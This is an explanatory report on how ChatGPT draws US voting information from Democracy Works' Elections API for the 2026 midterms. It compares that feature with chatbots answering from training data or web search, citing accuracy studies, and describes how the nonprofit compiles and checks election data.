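# OpenAI and Democracy Works: voting information in ChatGPT

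## What OpenAI and Democracy Works agreed

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can tell people in the United States how, where and when to vote, using information that Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, compiles from election offices. OpenAI announced the arrangement in May 2026 and said on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, that it was live. That autumn, a voter who asked ChatGPT where to vote should have received the answer in the chat, with a link to an official election website for checking it.

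The feature, which OpenAI calls an integration, covers voting logistics such as registration, deadlines, ID rules, voting methods and voting locations. OpenAI has not presented it as a source on candidates or issues. Without the integration, ChatGPT answers from patterns the model learned in training or from web pages it retrieves when asked. In 2024 OpenAI took a simpler approach and had ChatGPT send Americans who asked about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a website of the National Association of Secretaries of State.

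The potential audience is large. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

### The announcement of 27 May

The plan first appeared in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), a web page on the company's whole election programme. In the page's one sentence on Democracy Works, OpenAI said it would work with the nonprofit to "display reliable information about voting and registration processes", including voting locations and other logistics, when people asked about those topics. The rest of the programme includes live vote counts from the Associated Press in the US and Brazil, security tools for makers of voting systems, watermarks on AI-generated images and a ban on political advertising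 in ChatGPT. The first news report of the plan, Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections*, noted that AI companies were widely criticised in 2024 over chatbots' inaccurate and misleading election information.

Democracy Works (2026) published a more detailed statement the same day, which said the information comes from its Elections API, a paid data service. An API lets one computer program request structured data from another. For instance, a program can send a request in a fixed format for the next election in a given county and receive dates such as the registration deadline as labelled values, so it doesn't have to find them in the text of a web page.

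According to Democracy Works, the data cover all upcoming federal, state, county, municipal, sub-municipal and school board elections for jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. They include voting locations, ballot information, registration support and voter ID requirements. The threshold probably matters little in a midterm, since residents of a small town vote in the same federal and state contests as everyone else, but it could matter a good deal to someone asking about that town's council election.

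This described what Democracy Works has, and ChatGPT may not use all of it. Ballot information is the clearest example, because OpenAI didn't mention it in May or October. The feature was also unfinished in May. Democracy Works promised more news "as the integration takes shape" and gave the timing only as "this fall".

### The update of 20 October

OpenAI announced the launch in an update to the page it had published in May. It said the integration was "now live in the U.S. across languages", but did not list the languages. The information covers registration, deadlines, voting locations and "other election requirements", which presumably include ID rules. OpenAI said Democracy Works compiles the information with election offices and monitors for changes during the election. Answers also link to official websites.

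In May, OpenAI wrote of both directing people to reliable sources and displaying information, which could have meant a feature that provided little more than links. By October, its wording made clear that information comes "directly into ChatGPT", with links for checking it. OpenAI also wrote that election officials remain the authority on voting rules and certified results.

OpenAI has not published the feature's launch date. "Now live" could describe a launch on 20 October or one some weeks earlier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company's running log of new features, do not help with the date because no entry between mid-August and 30 October covers the integration. The 20 October entry is about locked chats. The omission is a little odd, since flashcards and sticker packs both got entries in those months.

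Some indirect evidence suggests a late start. On 30 September the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that supports state officials on elections, published *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), a conversation between its president and the chief executive of Democracy Works. The introduction still used the future tense, saying that the Elections API "will supply" data to the largest AI platforms during the midterm cycle. Five days later, when NPR asked OpenAI for comment on voters' use of chatbots, a spokesperson pointed to the election page, which then carried only the May plan. Neither fact is strong evidence, because States United did not name OpenAI in that sentence and a press office may well point to an old page when a feature is new. A launch between the end of September and 20 October seems most likely, but OpenAI could have started earlier without announcing it.

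### What a voter could still do on 20 October

A few weeks matter because registration information expires. Every state deadline for the 3 November election fell on or after 2 October, so a September launch would have preceded them all. By 20 October, the last day to register by mail, treated here as the ordinary deadline, had passed in 38 states, according to Ballotpedia's *Voter registration deadlines, 2026*. That table omits California, but Vote Clock's *Voter Registration Deadlines 2026* (2026) gives the state's deadline as 19 October, which brings the total to 39. In seven of the 39, including Pennsylvania and Michigan, the deadline fell on the day before OpenAI's update.

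Voters who missed the ordinary deadline could still register in some states. *Map of states where you can still register to vote* (Skinner, 2026) lists 21 states that allowed registration on Election Day, including 13 of the 39. Nebraska and North Carolina did not allow it, but they accepted in-person registration until 23 and 31 October respectively. In the other 24 of the 39, these lists show no remaining way to register.

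| Position on 20 October 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Registration closed (24) | Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Carolina, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, West Virginia |
| Mail deadline passed, in-person registration still possible (15) | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Mexico, North Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |
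| Ordinary deadline still ahead (10) | Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, New York, Utah, Vermont, Virginia, Washington |
| No voter registration (1) | North Dakota |

The integration's usefulness to someone who first used it on 20 October therefore depended heavily on the state. Texas had closed registration on 5 October, so a registered Texan could still use ChatGPT to find a polling place, but an unregistered one could no longer register for the election. In Wisconsin, the deadline to register by mail had passed on 14 October, but residents could still register at the polls. If ChatGPT gave only the mail deadline, an unregistered resident might not have voted because they thought it was too late to register.

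### Democracy Works and the 10,000 jurisdictions

Organisations like Democracy Works exist because of these differences. The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, and each publishes voting information in its own way, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026). Registration rules also vary by state. For the November election, Pennsylvania required a mailed registration form to arrive by the deadline, while Ohio required only a postmark by the deadline. Louisiana accepted online registrations for eight days after its mail deadline. South Carolina had three deadlines within four days, for registering in person, online and by mail.

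In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, gave Harrison County as an example of a place name that can mislead. Seven other states have a county with that name, so a voter who leaves out the state may get another county's information. Structured data alone does not solve this problem, because a program still has to request the right Harrison County.

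Democracy Works, based in Brooklyn and led by chief executive Luis Lozada, marked 15 years of work on Election Day 2026. Its Elections API covers thousands of elections a year, with data that its own researchers compile and update. It also runs TurboVote, which offers voters in all 50 states voting guides, registration help and election reminders. It works with state and local election administrators through the Voting Information Project, which collects the locations of polling places, early voting sites and ballot drop-off points.

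Democracy Works gets part of its money from donations, which it solicits on its website. When it announced a gift from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, it said the gift was the largest it had received. In *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, Stoll pointed to money from George Soros's Open Society and from Pierre Omidyar, and to the group's support for expanded mail-in voting. Stoll argued that the nonprofit leans left and that its material could colour what chatbots tell voters.

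Stoll's objection is relevant to how much voters will trust Democracy Works, and the service depends on that trust. But it is weak evidence of bias in the data. Stoll cited no wrong date, location or rule. The one example from TurboVote's text is a description of a senator's job that mentions impeachment trials, which the Constitution does assign to the Senate. Polling places and deadlines leave less room for slant than descriptions of candidates, although someone still has to decide how prominently to present options such as voting by mail.

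### The terms

Neither organisation's announcement mentions a price, contract length or exclusivity. OpenAI may be paying a fee, since the Elections API is a paid service, but neither party has confirmed this. By contrast, OpenAI's multi-year licence for Associated Press vote-count data runs through the 2028 US elections, according to *OpenAI Partners With AP, Targets Cyber Threats in Major Election Integrity Push*. No end date is public for the Democracy Works arrangement, so it is unclear whether the integration will still be available for the next federal election.

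Democracy Works also supplies OpenAI's competitors, so the agreement is evidently not exclusive on its side. It has worked with Google since 2018. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) announced that reliable election information would be available in Google Search, including its AI-written answers, and would soon reach the Gemini app. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, planned a banner for the midterms that would send US users to TurboVote. Democracy Works later announced, in a notice alongside its *Civic Engagement Is For All Of Us*, that Claude would also begin using Democracy Works' information in answers about where to vote and what to bring to the polls. It is not public whether OpenAI may take election data from other suppliers.

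A shared supplier is convenient for election offices, which can correct a polling place listing once and have the change reach several companies' products. But a mistake in Democracy Works' records could also appear in more than one chatbot.

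## How ChatGPT answers voting questions without supplied data

ChatGPT answered voting questions for years before the integration, and it still responds without Democracy Works' data when a question falls outside the feature, as questions about candidates appear to. It can answer from what it learned in training, search the web and answer from the results, or refer the voter to another website. One reply can combine these, for instance by giving a deadline from a news article and then recommending the state's election site.

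### Answers from memory

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Each wrong prediction leads to small adjustments in the model's internal numbers, which come to reflect facts that many documents repeat. When someone asks how to register in Nevada, the model generates a reply piece by piece, using wording that its training makes likely. It contains no table of registration deadlines that an election office could correct, and it usually has no record of which page a rule came from or how old that page was.

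Election offices keep changing rules and polling places after a model's training data end, so an answer from memory can be out of date. Newer training data do not fully solve the problem. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that in January 2024, election officials and other experts rated half of the answers from five AI models inaccurate, and one in five of those from OpenAI's GPT-4. Four of the five models, including GPT-4, gave a registration deadline weeks before the election for Nevada, which had allowed same-day registration since 2019. The training data very probably included that change, but they also included many years of older pages.

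When the training data contain little relevant information, the model can still generate a plausible date or address, because registration deadlines usually fall in the month before an election and polling places are often schools, churches or libraries. Readers can't tell an invented deadline from a real one by its wording, and an answer drawn from training data usually comes without a link they could use to check it.

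Memory works best for facts that many documents repeat and that rarely change, such as the month of U.S. general elections. It is less reliable for polling place locations, which may appear on only one county web page and may change before the next election.

### Answers from web search

A web search gives the model newer text. ChatGPT turns the question into one or more search queries, retrieves pages or excerpts, adds them to the model's input, and writes an answer with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI has increasingly relied on it for elections. On its 2026 election page, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "can search the web to provide stronger answers with source links". That statement does not specify how often ChatGPT searches when someone asks about voting.

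Before writing an answer, ChatGPT may not search at all, may search for Harrison County without the state, or may retrieve a county page that still lists the polling places for 2024. Several major news organisations also block AI companies from collecting their articles, so a search draws more heavily on the sources that remain open, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter whose author sits on Democracy Works' board. The blocking probably matters more for political news than for voting logistics, since election offices want people to find their pages.

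The model can also misread an accurate page. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide to faults in chatbots' answers about news, lists out-of-date statements, a lack of fidelity to sources and inaccurate scope. Scope errors are easy to make with voting rules. For instance, an answer that gave Louisiana's deadline for registering by mail as the deadline for everyone would have been wrong by eight days for people registering online, even if it linked to a genuine official page.

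Links help only if they work and support the answer. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the major chatbots on election conspiracy theories, one in three answers contained broken links or misleading citations. In an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), the centre's Lawrence Norden said many of the broken links led to federal government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. The rate may well be lower for questions about voting logistics, because states and counties run their own election sites.

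Search can still produce accurate answers when the question is well formed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots with 2,100 questions about the day's news over two weeks in February 2026. Many of the chatbots answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, according to a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). Accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Voters often ask such questions without knowing it. For example, someone who has just moved to North Dakota might ask for the registration deadline, although the state has no voter registration.

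Results have been worse in at least one election that received less attention from AI companies. Anchor Change reported that Demos, a British think tank, asked AI services about three Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34 percent of its questions. Some replies gave the wrong election date, and some falsely told voters to bring ID to the polling station. That figure also counts invented scandals, so the rate for voting logistics alone could be lower.

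### Referral and CanIVote.org in 2024

A referral avoids most of these errors because the reply doesn't need to contain a date or an address. The system only has to recognise a question about voting procedure and add a link to a trusted site. A referral can still fail if the system misses an unusually worded question or the voter doesn't follow the link.

OpenAI announced its CanIVote.org arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State in January 2024. In a letter to Senator Mark Warner that May, Makanju (2024), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote that the arrangement applied to "certain procedural election-related questions". She gave where to vote as an example but did not list the others.

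CanIVote.org is mainly a directory. A visitor chooses a topic and a state, then follows a link to that state's own page. A voter looking for a polling place therefore went from ChatGPT to CanIVote.org and then to the state's lookup tool, where they entered an address. ChatGPT didn't need polling place data to direct voters this way.

In the month before the 2024 election, roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org, according to OpenAI. On Election Day and the day after, around 2 million responses encouraged people looking for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. These figures count responses, so the same person may be counted more than once. OpenAI did not report how many people followed the links, or how many voting questions ChatGPT answered without a link.

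The referral to CanIVote.org may also have applied only inside ChatGPT. None of the GPT-4 answers that Angwin and colleagues collected ten days after OpenAI's announcement mentioned the site. They queried GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, as an outside company's app would, so their test doesn't show what ChatGPT users saw.

OpenAI committed to the CanIVote.org referrals only through Election Day 2024. By the time researchers tested ChatGPT for the midterms, it was answering most voting questions itself.

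### The States United tests

The best evidence on how ChatGPT answers voting questions without supplied data comes from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which covers ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search. In September and October 2025, researchers asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They collected 497 responses, 281 of them from ChatGPT.

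In January and February 2026 they collected another 402 responses, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. This time they also asked where to vote, how to vote by mail, when a mail ballot would arrive, how officials count results and who was running for state office. They used the free version of ChatGPT without logging in. In both rounds, they checked factual claims against official state election websites and marked a response inaccurate if any verifiable claim was wrong.

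ChatGPT's error rate fell from 8.2 percent in the autumn, or about 23 responses, to zero in the winter. It is unclear what the mistakes were. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* cited wrong candidates and false guidance on polling sites as examples, but the autumn questions were about registration and election dates.

The improvement looks real, although the two rounds used different questions and states. Based on States United's percentages, about 160 of the winter responses came from ChatGPT. At the autumn error rate, about 13 of them would have contained a mistake, so finding none was probably not luck. Web search may be part of the reason. ChatGPT's winter responses averaged 10.2 links each, which suggests that it searched the web for most of them.

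Even with no errors in 160 responses, ChatGPT's true error rate could be as high as about 2 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the sample size. At that rate, 1 million answers about voting, as many as the referrals OpenAI counted in 2024, would include 20,000 wrong ones. The 2 percent estimate assumes that voters ask about the same things as the researchers, in similar states.

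Google's error rate also fell to zero, from 6.9 percent, but this is less impressive because around 2 February Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Many of its later responses contained nine words of standard text and no claims that could be wrong. To test personalisation, the researchers had set up a Google account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of US elections, but all 79 of its responses were lists of links, which spoiled the test.

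#### Links to official websites

States United considers it more important that a response direct the voter to the state's election website, although that goal is debatable. ChatGPT mentioned such a site in only 39.4 percent of its winter responses. Some responses correctly explained how to register without mentioning the website where the voter could do it.

ChatGPT mentioned a state site in 88.2 percent of responses about the closest polling location and in 33.6 percent of responses to other questions. States United attributes the difference to AI platforms being unable to match a voter's address to precinct maps in real time, so they have to send the voter to a lookup tool. ChatGPT was apparently most likely to refer people elsewhere when it had no answer. Deadlines are easier to find on the web, so it could provide them without a referral.

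The 39.4 percent figure probably understates how many responses included an official page. In the private browsing sessions, Google's lists averaged 1.6 links to state government sites but scored zero on this measure because no text recommended a state site. If the researchers treated ChatGPT's source links the same way, an official page among ten links would not have counted. A link to CanIVote.org probably wouldn't have counted either, since the site belongs to an association, not a state. The low score is still a fair criticism, because a voter looking at ten links may not know which one leads to the election office.

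#### Candidates and Wikipedia

ChatGPT did worst on candidates. Its list was incomplete in 88.9 percent of responses about races for governor, compared with 35.7 percent for attorney general and 28.6 percent for secretary of state. The samples were small, and the figure for governor appears to represent 16 of 18 responses. States United scored these responses as incomplete rather than inaccurate because the people ChatGPT named were real candidates. This choice affects the zero error rate. By contrast, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) grouped completeness and timeliness with accuracy.

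An incomplete list of candidates can mislead voters as badly as a false statement. Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, told CyberScoop that a response might name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, "so the voter thinks these are the [only] two people running". Timing explains some of the omissions. During the tests, Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor, and more people could still file. All ChatGPT and Google responses about that race were incomplete, compared with 44.4 percent for Pennsylvania. Complete lists should have been easier to find by October, when states had settled their ballots.

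Wikipedia supplied 429 of the 3,481 links in the winter responses from all the platforms tested, or 12.3 percent. Most of these had little to do with voting logistics. ChatGPT averaged five to seven Wikipedia links per response about candidates, which implies that those responses alone produced about two-thirds of the Wikipedia links. State and local government sites supplied 41.5 percent of all links, and nonprofits that States United considers trustworthy supplied 23.6 percent.

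### The 36 percent error rate

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on election questions and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of their answers. Bloomberg reported the results in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* on 20 May 2026, a week before OpenAI announced the integration.

Part of the gap comes from averaging four chatbots. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the share of all answers with an error was about 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. Forum AI's summary gives no separate figure for ChatGPT on elections. Grok's error rate on election questions was nearly 52 percent, about a fifth higher than its rate on all topics, according to the longer version of Bloomberg's story in The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy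 and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The average for the four chatbots rose by about the same proportion. If ChatGPT's rate did too, a rough estimate is that 11 percent of its election answers contained an error.

The questions were also very different. Forum AI gave the chatbots 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care, education and consumer matters. Its voting-relevant topics include election procedures, but also public opinion, Iran, the economy and AI. About one in three answers on these topics contained an error. A mistake about the Iranian navy may matter to someone choosing a candidate, but it doesn't misinform them about where to vote.

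Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports error rates of 27 percent for questions on the economy, prices and tariffs and 45 percent for those on Iran and war powers. Errors appeared in 44 percent of answers about breaking news, compared with 26 percent for questions that Forum AI labelled evergreen. Most questions about voting logistics are closer to evergreen, because states set the rules and deadlines well in advance. Neither Statement nor Forum AI's summary gives an error rate for election procedures alone.

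Differences in grading may explain some of the remaining gap. States United researchers compared a limited set of claims with official websites. Forum AI used AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86 percent of the time. Their 14 percent disagreement rate is larger than ChatGPT's 9 percent error rate, so the 9 percent figure could be much too high or too low. Answers about politics also tend to contain more figures, dates and quotations than answers about registration, and a single wrong one was enough to count as an error.

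| | States United | Forum AI |
|---|---|---|
| Products tested | ChatGPT and Google's AI answers | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok |
| Questions | Voting logistics, candidates and vote counting | News, politics and everyday topics |
| Responses | 899 | 12,542 |
| Grading | Researchers using official state websites | AI judges adjusted to match experts |
| ChatGPT responses with an error | 8.2% in autumn 2025, 0% in winter 2026 | About 9% across all topics |

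Forum AI also reported a 90 percent chance that a chatbot's answer about the midterms would be flawed. That figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, ran a headline claiming that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time", which considerably overstates the finding.

The States United result is the better guide for someone asking how to register, because the researchers asked that question. But they finished in February, months before the general election, and did not test late changes such as a county moving a polling place in the final week. After such a move, a web search could easily return the old address from a page that was correct a few days earlier.

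## How Democracy Works collects and checks election information

The Elections API is less likely than a web search to give an outdated polling place, because people check its information before a chatbot requests it. But Democracy Works can only publish what election offices have decided and announced.

If a county opens a library for early voting from 20 to 31 October, between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., the details reach the Elections API by two routes. Democracy Works' research team finds the start and end dates, along with deadlines and ID rules. The library's address and opening hours come through the Voting Information Project, in which election offices supply the locations.

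### Dates, deadlines and rules

Nicole Costa, who directs Democracy Works' research team, introduced its work in *What it Takes to Publish Accurate Election Information* (2026). The team starts before each calendar year by listing the election dates it already knows. At first, many entries contain little more than a name and a date. According to Democracy Works' *Our Research*, the team finds a large share of the elections in the first half of the year and leaves the detailed work until nearer each election so it can account for new laws and court cases.

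For the county's early voting dates, a researcher first checks the state and county election websites. If the dates are missing or unclear, the researcher emails or phones the election office. If the office is slow to confirm, the researcher can work out some dates from state law or local code, according to Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data*. For instance, if the law opened early voting 14 days before the election, voting would start on 20 October. Published notices and minutes from county and city councils can fill remaining gaps.

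Researchers can safely rely on the law for dates fixed by statute. This is riskier when counties have a choice, such as whether to add a weekend of early voting, because researchers would find the legal minimum and could miss the extra days.

Staff then turn the findings into instructions for voters. They do not use generative AI for research or writing, according to Democracy Works' *Transforming Election Data into Actionable Voting Guidance*. They aim for a ninth-grade reading level and keep each state's own terms, so some voters read about "mail ballots" and others about "absentee ballots". Simplifying a rule can make it less clear. For example, the style guide recommends "You will be asked to show ID to vote" over "Voters are required to show ID to vote". The first is friendlier but leaves more doubt about whether someone without ID can cast a ballot.

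### The two rounds of checks

When there is more than one official source, researchers compare them, which can expose a typo on a county website or a misreading of a statute. The team then does two rounds of quality assurance to confirm the election's dates, deadlines, rules and practices and to catch anything that changed during the research. It checks again later to keep the record current.

Democracy Works does not explain how the second round differs from the first, or whether a different person does it. A reviewer who relies on the first researcher's notes could easily repeat the same mistake.

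Unchecked records should not normally reach voters. In the first version of the Elections API, Democracy Works marked an election as incomplete until staff had gathered and checked its data. The API left incomplete elections out of its results unless a developer asked for them.

State election offices provide an outside check, but only for elections "at the state level and above", so they would have had a chance to correct the dates for the November midterms. A spring town council election does not appear to get this check, although mistakes are probably more likely there because researchers have fewer sources to compare.

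### The Voting Information Project

State and local election officials, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Google created the Voting Information Project in 2008, and Democracy Works has run it since 2018. More than 40 states and Washington, DC take part, according to Democracy Works' *Voting Information Project*. Participation is free and voluntary.

The library's address and hours come from the county or state election office, which exports its list of voting locations and uploads it to the project. Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) described the checks used at the time. Software scanned each file for missing ZIP codes, precincts without a voting location and localities without contact details for election staff. State officials then received an email request to log in to a private dashboard, correct the errors and submit the file again.

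Democracy Works staff still check the data, and the office that submitted them must then approve them for publication, according to the Voting Information Project. The project's staff do not use AI to gather, review or publish the information.

Automatic checks like these are better at finding missing entries than wrong ones. If the county had mistakenly listed the library it used in 2024, the file would still contain a real address and a valid ZIP code. The office is most likely to catch the error in its own review, but that review relies on the people who made the mistake.

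#### Late locations and different formats

Election offices release voting locations on different timelines and in different formats, and the locations often change as an election approaches, according to Democracy Works' *Where to Vote*. The project accepts several kinds of file, including at least three older versions of its own specification, and all of them have to be converted into one consistent set of records. An office may use lists of addresses to match voters to polling places, and the current version of the specification lets it add digital maps of the boundaries.

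The quality of the files evidently varies too. Democracy Works' *Your Official Election Information, Delivered* lists partner awards to Michigan's elections bureau for working to improve its data and to Indiana's election division for sending consistent updates before election days.

Where a state office cannot provide everything, Democracy Works turns to local offices, and its staff collect some locations themselves. This is presumably how it covers all 50 states when only "more than 40" are partners.

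The Voting Information Project usually publishes voting locations two to three weeks before an election, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the midterms, that would have been between 13 and 20 October. But Democracy Works tells prospective customers that they will get locations "well in advance of early voting". The two statements conflict wherever early voting opens more than three weeks before Election Day. The FAQ is undated, so the schedule may have improved since. If it has not, the locations may not have been available to an early voter who asked in September.

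Old locations should cause less trouble because Google's service, which publishes the project's data, automatically removes them after each election. A polling place from 2024 should not reappear there in 2026 unless an office submits it again.

### Data from Google, LegiScan and Ballotpedia

Democracy Works' *Elections API* page names three outside tools. Researchers use the Google Civic Information API, a free data service, to find OCD-IDs, which are standard codes for political areas such as states, counties and cities. These codes show where an election is taking place. Staff use LegiScan to follow bills in every state. Ballotpedia, a nonprofit, supplies information about candidates and ballot measures.

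| Information | Where it comes from | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, deadlines and ID rules | Election offices, laws and official notices | Democracy Works, plus state offices for statewide and federal elections |
| Voting locations and hours | Election offices, through the Voting Information Project | Democracy Works and the office concerned |
| Candidates and ballot measures | Ballotpedia | Not stated |
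| OCD-IDs | Google Civic Information API | Not stated |

Ballotpedia's role seems inconsistent with Democracy Works' statement to election offices that its research relies "solely on authoritative government sources". This inconsistency affects ChatGPT only if the integration uses ballot information.

Google is both a source and a customer. It supplies the OCD-IDs and publishes voting locations from the Voting Information Project. Google Maps and ChatGPT may therefore take a polling place from the same file, so their agreement is poor evidence that the address is right.

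An official website may not provide an independent check on Democracy Works' data, because twelve states used the organization's lookup tool in 2024 to help voters find information. A voter in one of those states could follow a chatbot's link to an official page and see the same record again.

### Coverage and its gaps

Democracy Works has published information on more than 14,000 elections since 2020. It covered more than 3,300 elections in 2025 alone, according to its *We Powered Democracy in 2025* (2025). In 2024 it listed more than 300,000 early voting sites, Election Day polling places and ballot drop boxes.

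Democracy Works usually includes an election if the jurisdiction has at least 5,000 people, although *Our Research* gives the threshold as 5,000 voters. A town of 6,000 could fall short of 5,000 voters because children and some other residents cannot vote. The team measures population with census data, which suggests that "people" is correct.

Neither version is a strict rule. Democracy Works often adds a smaller place once at least 100 TurboVote users live there. Coverage also depends on whether an area has an OCD-ID, so a large enough district could still be missing if it doesn't have one.

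In May, Democracy Works referred to "all upcoming" elections above the threshold, but *Our Research* says "we can't cover every single election in the country". Some states schedule local elections late or are slow to release the details, so the team's list becomes more complete as the dates approach.

For the 2026 general election, Democracy Works offered voting locations in all 50 states and Washington, DC. It did not say whether that included every county, or how many drop boxes might be missing. Coverage of primaries and local elections depends on which offices take part and when they publish. In a local election, a voter might get the correct registration deadline but no polling place, because researchers can sometimes calculate a deadline from the law but not an address.

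### Late changes

Court decisions can change election rules and political boundaries during an election year. According to Democracy Works' *Newsroom*, the US Supreme Court's spring 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* accelerated redistricting across the country. A new congressional map changes which contest appears on a voter's ballot, and it may lead a county to redraw precincts and reassign polling places.

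Tracking legislation alone would not catch such a change, so researchers also read court rulings and messages from election officials. There could still be a delay. If a judge extended a mail ballot deadline on the Friday before an election, Democracy Works would need to find out how the state planned to comply, and an appeal might reverse the order over the weekend.

If a burst pipe closed the library on the last day of early voting, the county would enter a replacement site, but some apps might not show the change immediately. Democracy Works says that such an update is "instantly distributed across the internet wherever the data appears", which is too strong because companies can store copies of the data. Google lets developers using its service keep voting locations for up to 24 hours unless it sets a different limit. An app that saved a polling place at 8 p.m. the night before an election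 could still show it at 8 p.m. on Election Day, when many polls have closed.

Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* warns developers against storing answers from the Elections API for "extended periods" but does not give a number of hours. The limit OpenAI follows, if any, is not public.

The longest delay may come before any of this, at the election office. Staff who have just lost a polling place need to find another building, move equipment and redirect voters, so they are unlikely to update a national database first.

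### The record of errors

Official sources also contain errors. Spotlight PA (2024), working with the news organisation Votebeat, found misspellings and other quirks in Pennsylvania's polling place lookup tool that affected as many as 85,000 of the state's 8.9 million voters, or about 1 percent. Counties enter the addresses and, according to the state, are responsible for correcting them. If a state exports the same street names to the Voting Information Project, the misspellings could prevent addresses from matching there too.

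The Pulitzer Center's *Mississippi Counties Change 54 Voting Precincts* (2024) reports that counties changed 54 precincts before the 2024 election and that incorrect information threatened to send some voters to the wrong place. A week before the election, Cobb County, Georgia, admitted in *Voters in Two Cobb Precincts Receive Incorrect Polling Location Information on Mailers* (2024) that its printed voter guide gave the wrong polling places for two precincts. Comparing sources could catch a mistake like Cobb County's if the correct address appeared elsewhere, but it would not help much if the county's own database were wrong.

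Reports of outages or of specific errors in Democracy Works' data from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because a voter sent to the wrong polling place would probably blame the county or the chatbot and might never learn where the address came from. The Elections API returns a link to a page where voters can report problems, but Democracy Works gives no error rate, log of corrections or independent audit in its descriptions of its research. The API's sales page advertises "proven uptime" without a figure.

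The closest thing to an outside audit dates from 2010, when Aristotle, a rival data company, compared Google's polling place tool with election agencies' own answers in 11 states and Washington, DC. Gizmodo reported error rates ranging from 0.001 percent in Iowa to 18 percent in Washington state, and an estimate that about 727,000 households would get incorrect information. Aristotle had a commercial interest in finding faults, and the tool combined the Voting Information Project's data with information taken directly from election boards. The test also took place eight years before Democracy Works took over the project, so the figures are weak evidence of its accuracy today. An auditor could still use the same method by taking a random sample of addresses in the last week before an election and comparing the Elections API's polling places with those that the counties confirm.

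## What the Elections API returns

The Elections API returns labelled values and short passages of guidance, which the requesting program has to turn into an answer. Democracy Works' public documentation lists the requests any customer can make and the fields they receive, but OpenAI has not said which of these ChatGPT uses.

### Authority and election records

The Elections API returns most of its information in two kinds of record. An authority record describes an election authority and the rules that usually stay the same from one election to the next. Each state and Washington, DC, has an authority record covering how to register, who can vote by mail, what ID voters need and how to contact the state election office. An election record holds the dates and deadlines of a single election.

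If someone in Alabama asks whether they need photo ID at the polls, the state's authority record is enough. If they ask for the registration deadline for the midterms, the program needs the election record. It can often answer both questions from the election record, which repeats some of the state's rules. This saves requests, but Democracy Works does not explain how it keeps the copies consistent when a law changes.

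Local authority records contain little more than contact details. They cover more than 8,500 county and municipal offices, compared with about 10,000 election jurisdictions nationwide. Some of the difference could come from offices that serve several jurisdictions, but some jurisdictions may be missing.

The API's record has a field for states where two offices share election work, because voters may not know which one to contact. In the documentation's sample record for Alabama, a Board of Registrars handles registration and an Absentee Election Manager handles mail ballots, so a voter with a missing mail ballot would lose time by calling the registrars. Democracy Works labels all of its sample records as fictional.

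### OCD-IDs and address matching

Both kinds of record use OCD-IDs to identify places. An OCD-ID starts with the country and adds smaller areas one at a time, so Harrison County, West Virginia, is `ocd-division/country:us/state:wv/county:harrison`. The seven other Harrison Counties have different states in their codes, so a program with the right code can't match the wrong county.

A code guessed from a place name may be wrong. According to the documentation for the first version of the API, Democracy Works includes the county in some municipalities' codes but not in others. The codes use parishes in Louisiana and boroughs in Alaska. It is safer for a program to look up the code or send the voter's address for Democracy Works to match.

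An election's code identifies the largest area in which every voter has something on the ballot. Pennsylvania's midterm election would therefore have the state's code, even though the ballot also includes local contests. Elections held in the same state or county at different times can share a code, so a program also has to check the date.

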